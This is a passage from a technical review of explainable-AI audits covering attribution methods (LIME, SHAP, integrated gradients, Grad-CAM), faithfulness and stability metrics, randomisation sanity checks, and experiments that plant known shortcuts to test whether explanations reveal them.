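# Explanation audits as pre-deployment checks for explainable AI

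## What an explanation audit measures and what it is meant to show

An explanation audit is a fixed procedure for measuring the explanations that accompany an AI system's outputs. Many machine-learning models compute an output from thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable, have built methods that add an explanation after the model produces an output. If a model predicts that a patient has the flu, the explanation might say that sneezing and headache raised the prediction and the absence of fatigue lowered it. A method that produces explanations is called an *explainer*. An explanation that gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output is called an *attribution*. For images, software usually draws the attribution as a coloured map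 of important regions, called a *heatmap* or, in many papers, a saliency map.

Researchers have proposed checking explanations before deployment for about as long as the popular explainers have existed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argued that accuracy on a test set is a weak basis for deploying a model, since real-world data often differ from the test data. They proposed that people also inspect a selection of predictions together with their explanations. An audit replaces this inspection with measurement. One reason to measure is that explainers disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

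### How four common explainers work

LIME, the explainer from the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It divides the input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of an image, and generates many variants with random parts missing. It runs the model on every variant and fits a linear formula with a small preset number of terms to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution.

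Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output over some background data, then reveals the features of the actual input one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order matters when features interact, so SHAP averages these changes over all possible orders. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so for most models the software has to approximate the average.

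Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. This explainer moves in a straight line from a reference input x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x, and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. The method computes how strongly the score for a chosen class responds to each grid and averages that response into one weight per grid (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, *Grad-CAM*). It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heatmap can be as coarse as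 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretches it to cover the picture.

A very small model helps to see what these methods return. It has three features and computes f = 4a + 2b + 0c. The input is a = b = c = 1, so the output is 6. SHAP for a linear model with independent features reduces to each coefficient times the feature's distance from its background average, and with a background of zeros that gives (4, 2, 0). Integrated gradients gives the same answer, because the slopes are 4, 2 and 0 everywhere on the line from zero. LIME recovers it too, provided its formula may have at least two terms. (Grad-CAM has no grids to work on here.)

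The attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients have *additivity*, meaning that they sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at a reference, in this case 6 − 0 = 6. Much of the literature calls this "completeness". Additivity does not determine how to divide the sum among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of zero and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

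The reference matters just as much. Suppose the input a is always 1 in the background data. Its SHAP attribution is then 4 × (1 − 1) = 0, although a has the largest coefficient in the model. The zero is correct, but it describes what sets this case apart from the usual one, not how much weight the model gives a. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that a heatmap or ranking means little until its producer states them.

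### Faithfulness and the deletion test

*Faithfulness*, which some papers call fidelity, is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. Testers usually measure it by changing the input and observing the output. Samek and colleagues (2015) did this in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* by disturbing the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed the idea into the now common *deletion test*. Testers remove features from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and record how far the output falls. They remove a feature by overwriting it with a *fill value*, such as zero, the average or, for an image, a blur. A sharp early fall is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

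The score is the area under the output curve. Write xₖ for the input after k of its K features have gone. With the starting output scaled to 1 and a fill input that yields an output of zero,

deletion area = (1/K) × Σ ½ [f(xₖ₋₁) + f(xₖ)] / f(x₀), summed over k = 1, …, K

and lower is better. For the attribution (4, 2, 0) and a fill value of 0, the tester removes a, then b, then c. The outputs are 6, 2, 0, 0 and the area is 0.28. Compare a useless explainer that ignores both model and input and always answers "c", in the form of the fixed attribution (0, 0, 6). Removing c, then a, then b gives 6, 6, 2, 0 and an area of 0.61. (The explainer leaves a and b tied. Removing b before a would make it 0.72.) A random ranking averages 0.50 on this model, so the test correctly places "always c" below guesswork.

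A deletion area is hard to interpret on its own, though. No ranking can score below 0.28 on this model. If the model were f = 2a + 2b + 2c, every ranking would score exactly 0.50, including the right one. The deletion area therefore works fairly well for comparing explanations of one model on one input, but is much less informative for comparing two different models.

Deletion scores also depend on the fill value, which replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions barely affects a good image classifier, because it can infer the missing detail from the surroundings, so they used constant grey levels for deletion instead. But constant patches have sharp edges, which can themselves serve as evidence. If an oval region is revealed on a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. A year earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues had raised the broader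 concern that an altered picture resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. They wrote that no empirical test they could think of separated such artefacts from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving explainer, which is why they turned to axioms. In their teaching slides *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) add that the choice of fill value favours explainers built on the same choice. Under deletion with zeros, SHAP with a background of zeros scores better than SHAP with a background drawn from the data.

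Another approach treats the attribution as a forecast. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the squared gap between the output change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs, averaged over a chosen set of disturbances. For (4, 2, 0), the gap is zero whatever the tester removes. For (0, 0, 6), the gap is 4 when a alone is removed, 2 for b alone and 6 for c alone, so the average squared gap is about 18.7. Removing all three at once, however, lowers the output by 6, exactly as this useless attribution predicts. This last case is the additivity check, and passing it proves little, because an explainer that always assigned the model's whole output to c would pass at every input. Criteria for faithfulness can thus disagree about the same explanation, a problem that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria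 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses.

### Stability, sparsity and plausibility

Three different things go by the name of stability or robustness, and they have different causes.

*Input stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. People tend to assume that an explanation for one case carries over to a nearly identical case, and an unstable explainer makes that assumption unsafe. It also leaves room for manipulation. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe medical images altered so slightly that the diagnosis stays the same and no eye can see the change, while the heatmap moves away from the tumour. A standard measure, from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation E within a small radius r of the input:

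max-sensitivity = max ‖E(y) − E(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Some variants divide that change by the distance between the inputs, while others average the changes so that a single outlier does not determine the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) used the ratio in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, they found that LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear model but varied greatly within small neighbourhoods for a two-layer neural network.

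*Repeatability* is how little an explanation changes when someone runs the explainer again on the same input and model. LIME draws a new random sample at every call, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes it as unstable by design. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, had thought it "fairly robust" to sampling noise because distant samples get little weight. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeat, but the explanation still depends on the sample that seed produces.

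*Retraining stability* is how little the explanation changes when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed. A change may come from the model rather than the explainer. If a and b always took the same value in the training data, a second run might produce f = 2a + 4b + 0c, which makes the same predictions on those data. A faithful attribution must then change from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 0) because the model's coefficients changed.

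*Sparsity* is how few features an explanation marks as important. It is a proxy for how easy the explanation is to read, since a list of two hundred weights may be accurate but useless to a loan officer or a doctor. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. Testers often measure it by checking whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object.

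The two explainers from the example now look like this, with r = 0.1 and SHAP supplying the correct attribution:

| | Correct: (4, 2, 0) | Always "c": (0, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs during deletion | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 2, 0 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Features marked as important | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of attributions (target: 6) | 6 | 6 |

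"Always c" scores best on stability and sparsity and ties on additivity. Its repeatability and retraining stability are also perfect, because it never changes. It could even score best on plausibility, if c were the feature an expert expected to matter. Yeh and colleagues likewise note that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation". An audit that measures stability therefore has to measure faithfulness too, and any score that combines the two needs to be read with care. The audit in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) computes a Trust Score, a weighted average of a robustness score and a fidelity score. With equal weights, an explainer that never changes gets half of the maximum Trust Score from robustness alone.

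Stability and faithfulness sometimes conflict. When the model itself changes quickly around the input, a faithful explanation must change quickly too. But explainers often add instability of their own, and removing it does not make the explanation less faithful. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input and in most cases improved both sensitivity and infidelity.

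### Three claims an audit may be asked to support

Someone who presents a good audit result may be claiming any of the following:

1. The explanation reflects the model.
2. The model relies on suitable evidence.
3. The model's decisions will be right in deployment.

Claim 1 is about the explainer. Auditors test it with experiments on the model, such as deletion tests, which they can run without knowing the correct answers. For example, the wafer-inspection audit in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tracks the model's output for the class it predicted, whether or not that prediction is correct, so a heatmap can score very well by faithfully explaining a wrong prediction.

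Claim 2 is about the model, and checking it requires outside knowledge of which features ought to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a feature is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use. No faithfulness score could have exposed the problem, because the explanation correctly showed which words the classifier relied on. The researchers spotted it because they knew that "Posting" has no connection with atheism. If *a* in the running example were such a word, (4, 2, 0) would still have a deletion area of 0.28, and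 its other results in the table would also stay the same.

Claim 2 also depends on claim 1, since the auditor sees the model's evidence only through the explainer. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the heatmap for an image of a car on a road highlights the road. Comparing it with a box drawn around the car gives the explanation a low score, even though the model may really have used the road. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) notes that an odd-looking heatmap can come from a sound explainer on a flawed model or from a flawed explainer on a sound model, and nobody can tell which by eye. A sensible-looking heatmap can also come from two flawed parts as well as from two sound ones. Covert and Lee conclude that comparisons with human annotations test the model and explainer jointly, so a poor result does not show which of them failed.

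Testing claim 3 requires correct answers from the setting where the system will be used. An attribution is computed from the model and the input, without the true label. Suppose the example model approves every case that scores above 5. The attribution for a = b = c = 1 is (4, 2, 0) whether the approval turns out well or badly. A model can also rely on suitable features but weigh them wrongly, and a model that relies on a shortcut will keep getting answers right for as long as the shortcut works. A narrower form of the claim, called *failure detection*, is that the explanation helps identify which individual predictions are probably wrong without using the true label.

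There are still serious arguments that explanations bear on claim 3. Samek and colleagues tracked an image classifier through training and found that heatmap quality, measured by their pixel test, rose with the network's performance. They suggested that heatmap quality could be used to judge a network without labels. Their evidence came from one small dataset, and they limited the suggestion to networks with the same layout and left a proper study to others. Ribeiro and colleagues report that non-experts who saw LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. That result depends on claim 2, since the explanations let people apply what they already knew about the subject.

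*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes the most ambitious argument. It contains a theorem about a reliable model and a compromised one that match on test accuracy, calibration (whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers) and coverage. A check on their explanations tells them apart, and their accuracy differs in deployment. This is a good reason to look at explanations as well as test scores, because the test scores in such a case don't reveal the difference. The theorem does not show that a model that passes the explanation check will decide correctly. Even if the explanations pass, the deployment site can differ from the test data in a way that no feature records.

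### Current practice

Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature for automatic measures of explanation quality and found more than 400 in 362 sources. They sorted these metrics, many of which were small variations on each other, into 41 groups. Faithfulness gets the most attention, with 18 groups directly targeting it, while only two groups deal mainly with whether explanations stay the same across repeated evaluations. Few of the metrics come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones, which a pass-or-fail check before deployment would require. Subhash and colleagues also note that papers use both "robustness" and "stability" for the same property, and some may call it "fidelity".

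Recent audits therefore measure several properties at once. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits explanations based on higher-level concepts in images, measuring attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency. Its stability test adds a date or a logo to the image and checks whether the explanation still identifies the same concepts. Sarpong and Commey recommend that any study relying on attributions use at least one sanity check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, a combination that "Always c" would fail.

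Most working practice seems to fall well short of an explanation audit. For *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers in a project. Among the difficulties they reported, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To evaluate explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% relied on sanity checks, 35.3% used quantitative metrics and 11.8% ran user studies, while 23.5% either never evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Each respondent counts for about three percentage points, and the group may well have been keener on explainers than most. Even so, the most common check, agreement with experts, measures plausibility, so a faulty explainer can pass it.

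The same authors used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Researchers who publish explainers test them much more formally than many of the people who use them do.

The term "sanity check" comes from software work, where it means a simple test that can expose a fault but cannot show that there is none. For example, a programmer might try a new sorting routine on a short list. If the list comes back out of order, the routine is faulty, but a routine that sorts it correctly may still fail on an empty list or one with repeated entries. Covert and Lee say that failing such checks is not acceptable for an explainer, but that many methods will pass them. The best-known check for explainers, the *randomisation test*, replaces the model's weights or training labels with random ones to see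 whether the explanations change. "Always c" fails this test, but an explainer that computed the correct attribution and then reversed the ranking would pass.

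## Testing whether an explanation depends on the trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test in two versions, one for the model's weights and one for its training labels. They worried that researchers chose explainers by how good the heatmaps looked. An edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture, uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps then in use. Edges also tend to outline the main object, so a viewer who expects a classifier to rely on the bird in a picture will be satisfied by a heatmap that shows the bird's outline.

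Later work has narrowed what the 2018 results show about particular explainers. The weight test is still one of the easiest checks for an auditor to run, because it needs no correct answers and no retraining.

### Scrambling the weights

The weights are the numbers a network learns in training. The auditor computes a heatmap for an image, replaces the weights with random numbers while keeping the network's layout, and recomputes the heatmap for that image. The auditor then measures how similar the two heatmaps are. In the running example, f = 4a + 2b + 0c, the random coefficients might be −1, 3 and 2. SHAP's attribution then changes from (4, 2, 0) to (−1, 3, 2), while "always c" returns (0, 0, 6) both times.

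Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network in three ways. First, they randomised all the layers at once. Second, they started at the output layer and randomised one more layer at each step until they reached the bottom, which took 17 steps in their largest network. Third, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The cumulative runs show how much of the network must be randomised before the heatmap changes, and the single-layer runs show which layers the heatmap depends on.

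The largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The others were small networks, some convolutional and some not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). To compare heatmaps, the researchers used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated
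- the same correlation on absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the class
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each patch

They calibrated the four measures on 50 ImageNet pictures by comparing real plain-gradient heatmaps with pure noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score after randomisation means that the heatmap still partly resembles the original.

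The plain gradient, which records how steeply the class score responds to each pixel, and Grad-CAM both changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. This explainer works backwards through the network as the gradient does, but it discards negative values at every ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the test. In a separate example, the researchers compared the guided backpropagation map of a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays with one from a fully random copy, and found the two virtually indistinguishable.

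Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its heatmap after several rounds of randomisation, and SSIM and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Whether integrated gradients passed therefore depends on which measure the auditor picks, and someone who looked only at the heatmap would probably say that nothing had changed.

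### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, the auditor shuffles the training labels so that they have nothing to do with the images, then trains a new network of the same design. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. A network can only do this by memorising, and these networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared heatmaps from networks trained on the real and shuffled labels, using the same test images.

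For example, if a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as a model trained on the correct diagnoses, those heatmaps could not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

The gradient changed substantially again, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. With integrated gradients, many signs flipped but the digit's shape remained, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate one.

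### Why a heatmap can survive

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged slope by the pixel's distance from the reference, which doesn't depend on the model. For example, a linear model with weights 4, 2 and 3, applied to three pixels with brightness 10, 1 and 0 and a black reference, gives the attribution (40, 2, 0). Replacing the weights with random values of −3, 5 and 1 changes it to (−30, 5, 0). The order of the pixels by absolute value stays the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but it is −0.5 when signs are kept. The plain gradient changes from (4, 2, 3) to (−3, 5, 1), and its rank correlation is −0.5 on absolute values. A black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, which is why the effect is so strong for MNIST, where the whole background is black.

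Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much this factor contributes. On an Inception network, they computed integrated gradients with and without it. Without it, the SSIM after randomisation was roughly half as high, and the heatmaps looked random from about the third layer of the cascade. They then ran the weight test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The explanations changed with or without the factor, and their median similarity to the original was close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software sums the attributions over that list to score the word, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel and little of the input's own structure is left. The experiments were small and mostly used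 single inputs, with averages over ten as a check. Even so, the same explainer looks insensitive on photographs and sensitive on text, which makes it hard to certify an explainer for all uses with a single test.

The layout of a convolutional network is another reason. Adebayo and colleagues worked through the simplest case, in which one 3 × 3 filter w slides over the image, a ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the output f is the sum of the rest. Let g be 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

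∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ gᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ × wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1

Inside a uniform patch, all nine values of g are equal, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, the values of g differ and so does the gradient, which makes the edge appear in the heatmap even if the filter's weights are random. This effect was only suggested for deep networks, and the plain gradient did change in the deep networks tested. For guided backpropagation, a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues found that under certain conditions it partly reconstructs the input image.

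### The objection from the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the 2018 experiments don't establish that guided backpropagation ignores the model. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the trained network's heatmap should highlight it. A random network can still carry a decent representation of the picture, so its heatmap may well highlight the digit too. The two heatmaps can therefore match even when the explainer works correctly. ImageNet photos, which often have a single centred object, may have the same problem.

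In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it influences both what the trained model learns and which images the auditor tests. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to average over several tasks t that the image x could belong to:

effect of the model on the heatmap = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

S is the heatmap, Mₜ is the model trained on task t, and M′ is the random model. The 2018 weight test is the special case where the sum includes only the natural task.

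They then built tasks in which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than a random one. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. The third used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the random network's heatmap covered both pictures, while the trained network's covered only the espresso.

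This refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence is example heatmaps judged by eye, the practice the 2018 paper warned against, although here the researchers knew in advance where the right answer was. It covers only the weight test and two explainers, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

The objection is less helpful to someone who wants to use guided backpropagation on an ordinary photograph. If the trained and random networks produce the same heatmap for that photograph, the heatmap may be correct, but nobody can use it to learn what training changed. Yona and Greenfeld instead point out that both explainers pass their version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either. They suspect that the whole approach is too weak to distinguish between the many available explainers.

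The downward cascade also needs careful interpretation, because the lower layers stay trained until the last few steps and a faithful heatmap may therefore keep part of its structure. Even a fully random network has some built-in structure. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which randomly initialised networks, fitted to a single picture, can remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. A sound explainer may therefore produce somewhat similar heatmaps before and after randomisation, and none of these papers gives a principled threshold for how much similarity is too much.

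### The same explainer on different networks

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to networks that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used three detectors (EfficientDet-D0, SSD and Faster R-CNN) and four explainers (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a version of each that averages over noisy copies of the image). They randomised the detectors' weights and scored the heatmaps on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the randomised network's heatmap still highlighted only the object in question. The highest possible score was 7.

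| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The noise-averaged versions scored the same as the originals. The choice of detector affected scores more than the choice of explainer, and the researchers could explain why for guided backpropagation. That method discards negative values at ReLU units, but EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the result is close to the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation therefore gets full marks on this detector, although it is notorious for failing the test.

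These scores are subjective and come from 15 sampled detections. SSIM, the more objective measure, also had problems. Randomising the weights of Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns resembled each other even when the grid had shifted across the image. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude at one point that all the explainers pass on all the detectors, since every heatmap changed somewhat, but elsewhere they describe Faster R-CNN as failing. Both verdicts are defensible because there is no agreed threshold. They also found that sensitivity varied between object classes and recommend testing each class separately.

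### What other tests miss, and what this one misses

An explainer that ignores the model can get the highest possible score for stability. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose four axioms for a reliable explanation. It should change little when the input changes slightly, treat redundant features consistently, and stay similar both after minor updates or retraining of the model and under mild shifts in the data. They score each property as 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average change in the explanation.

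They then prove that a random explanation satisfies the first, third and fourth axioms, provided it is independent of the input and the model. The explainer draws one random vector Z at the start and returns it for every query. The change under any input disturbance δ is

E(x + δ) − E(x) = Z − Z = 0

and the same subtraction works for a new model or new data. The second axiom fails because two features that carry the same information have no reason to get equal numbers in Z. Even that protection is thin. An explainer that gave every feature the same fixed number would treat duplicates equally, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explainer earns the maximum score. In one of their comparisons, a constant explainer had a perfect score for stability over time, but a linear model built on the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in the target. The gradient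 multiplied by the input scored only 0.21 for stability over time, and its top features explained 87% of the variation. The researchers conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend pairing it with a test of usefulness.

A randomisation test detects the fixed vector because Z stays the same after the auditor scrambles every weight. The third axiom says explanations should barely change when the model barely changes, and the fixed vector satisfies it by ignoring the model. The test checks roughly the reverse, that explanations change a lot when someone destroys the model.

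Now suppose that the explainer draws a new random vector at every call. Its output after randomisation has nothing in common with its output before, so every similarity measure is close to zero, and it passes as convincingly as any explainer can. Sengupta and colleagues treat this kind of noise separately, as an example of poor input stability. On the running example, the two kinds of noise compare with the correct attribution and its reversal as follows:

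| Explainer | Small input change | Second run | Random weights | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (4, 2, 0) | small change | same | changes | 0.28 |
| Random vector, drawn once | same | same | same (fails) | 0.50 on average |
| Random vector, new each call | large change (fails) | changes (fails) | changes | 0.50 on average |
| Correct ranking, reversed | small change | same | changes | 0.72 |

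Only the deletion test detects the reversed ranking. An auditor who runs the randomisation test should also run the explainer twice on the original model, because a drop in similarity after randomisation is weak evidence that the explanation depends on the trained model if two runs on that model already disagree.

### Checking the metrics themselves

The scores that auditors rely on can fail sanity checks too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues applied similar checks to faithfulness metrics and concluded that the metrics were statistically unreliable, according to Padmanabhan and colleagues. It is therefore risky to settle a dispute between explainers with a single faithfulness score.

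The infidelity score, which is the squared gap between predicted and actual output changes, can mislead when compared across networks. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tracked it for integrated gradients while randomising an Inception network from the top layer down. Averaged over ten images, the score was 2.8 for the trained network, 0.06 after the last layer was randomised, about 1,200 after the next block and about 12.7 million after the block below that. On BERT it stayed around 10⁻¹⁷ throughout. They attribute the rise to the randomised network's rougher function, which makes the integral harder to approximate, and replacing ReLU with a smoother unit lowered the score considerably. Output scale also matters, because doubling a model's output and its attributions quadruples the squared gap. The drop to 0.06 does not mean that the network had become more trustworthy, since the explanation may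 only have been more faithful to a network with a random last layer.

Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their reliability scores with three different distance measures, and the rankings of explainers hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. This consistency is useful but not very reassuring on its own, because the same family of scores ranks a constant explainer highest.

### What a failure and a pass support

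A failure is evidence against claim 1, that the explanation reflects the model, but only for the explainer, network and kind of image that the auditor tested. The evidence is strongest when the trained network should rely on something that the random one would not be expected to single out, as with the espresso and the baboon. If the picture has one centred object, a failure may only mean that the picture was a poor choice, and the auditor can repeat the test on a scene with several objects before discarding the explainer. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

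A pass removes one objection to claim 1, that the explainer would have produced the same output for an untrained network. It is not evidence for or against claim 2. If someone scrambled the weights of the classifier that recognised atheist messages by the word "Posting", it would stop relying on that word and LIME's explanation would change, but the deployed model would still use the shortcut. A pass also has no bearing on claim 3. In the label test, one of the two networks is no better than chance on new images, and a good explainer should describe that network's memorised rules as faithfully as it describes the working network. Chest X-ray models have passed the weight test even though their heatmaps did not reveal the models' errors.

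## Planting a known shortcut to see whether explanations reveal it

An explainer can pass the randomisation test and still fail to reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence. The best argument that explanations do help is that researchers have found shortcuts in real models by looking at heatmaps.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics over small patches of a picture and passes them to a linear model. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions, working backward to the pixels.

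The researchers had only a general suspicion that such classifiers rely on context, such as the water around a boat. People in the field had speculated about how much they do, and the study set out to measure it. The researchers had no particular reason to suspect the horse category, where the two classifiers did almost equally well (80.5% and 81.6% average precision). The network's heatmaps covered the horse, but the Fisher vector heatmaps concentrated on the bottom-left corner, where a careful look revealed a small copyright tag.

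To confirm the finding, the researchers erased the tag. The Fisher vector heatmap changed completely and the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network was unaffected. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, also ran the reverse test. They pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, and the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. They found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images, in a benchmark that people had used for almost a decade without noticing. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.)

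Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. It sorted the horse heatmaps into four groups, two of them centred on the tag. It also exposed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. The software padded pictures to make them square, the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

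These are real discoveries of shortcuts that nobody had named in advance. But the tag and the padding were both in pictures the researchers already had, always near the edge. Published cases of this kind also record only the successes. The clustering step has limits too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with data in which very few examples break the link between the shortcut and the label.

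### The 2022 experiment

To count the shortcuts that explanations miss as well as those they reveal, an experimenter has to know which models use a shortcut. The simplest way to know is to plant one, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded knee X-rays for arthritis, and classified photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three artefacts: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background.

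They added one artefact to the training images of a single class, for example the tag to every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty class, and then trained a network as usual. This does not guarantee that the network uses the tag, so they took images without the artefact that the network had assigned to some other class, and measured

shortcut score = P(network predicts the tagged class once the artefact is added)

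A network counted as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as a normal model if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class. The researchers trained five networks of each kind from different random seeds.

They tested three types of explanation:

- **Feature attribution.** They used the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image.
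- **Concept activation.** In a method called TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as wrists or hospital tags. The software finds the direction v in the network's internal values h that separates these images from others. The sensitivity of a class score f to the concept is ∇f(h) · v, or how fast the score rises as h moves in that direction.
- **Training-point ranking.** This orders the training images by their influence on one prediction, meaning how much the error on the test image would change if a given training image counted for more.

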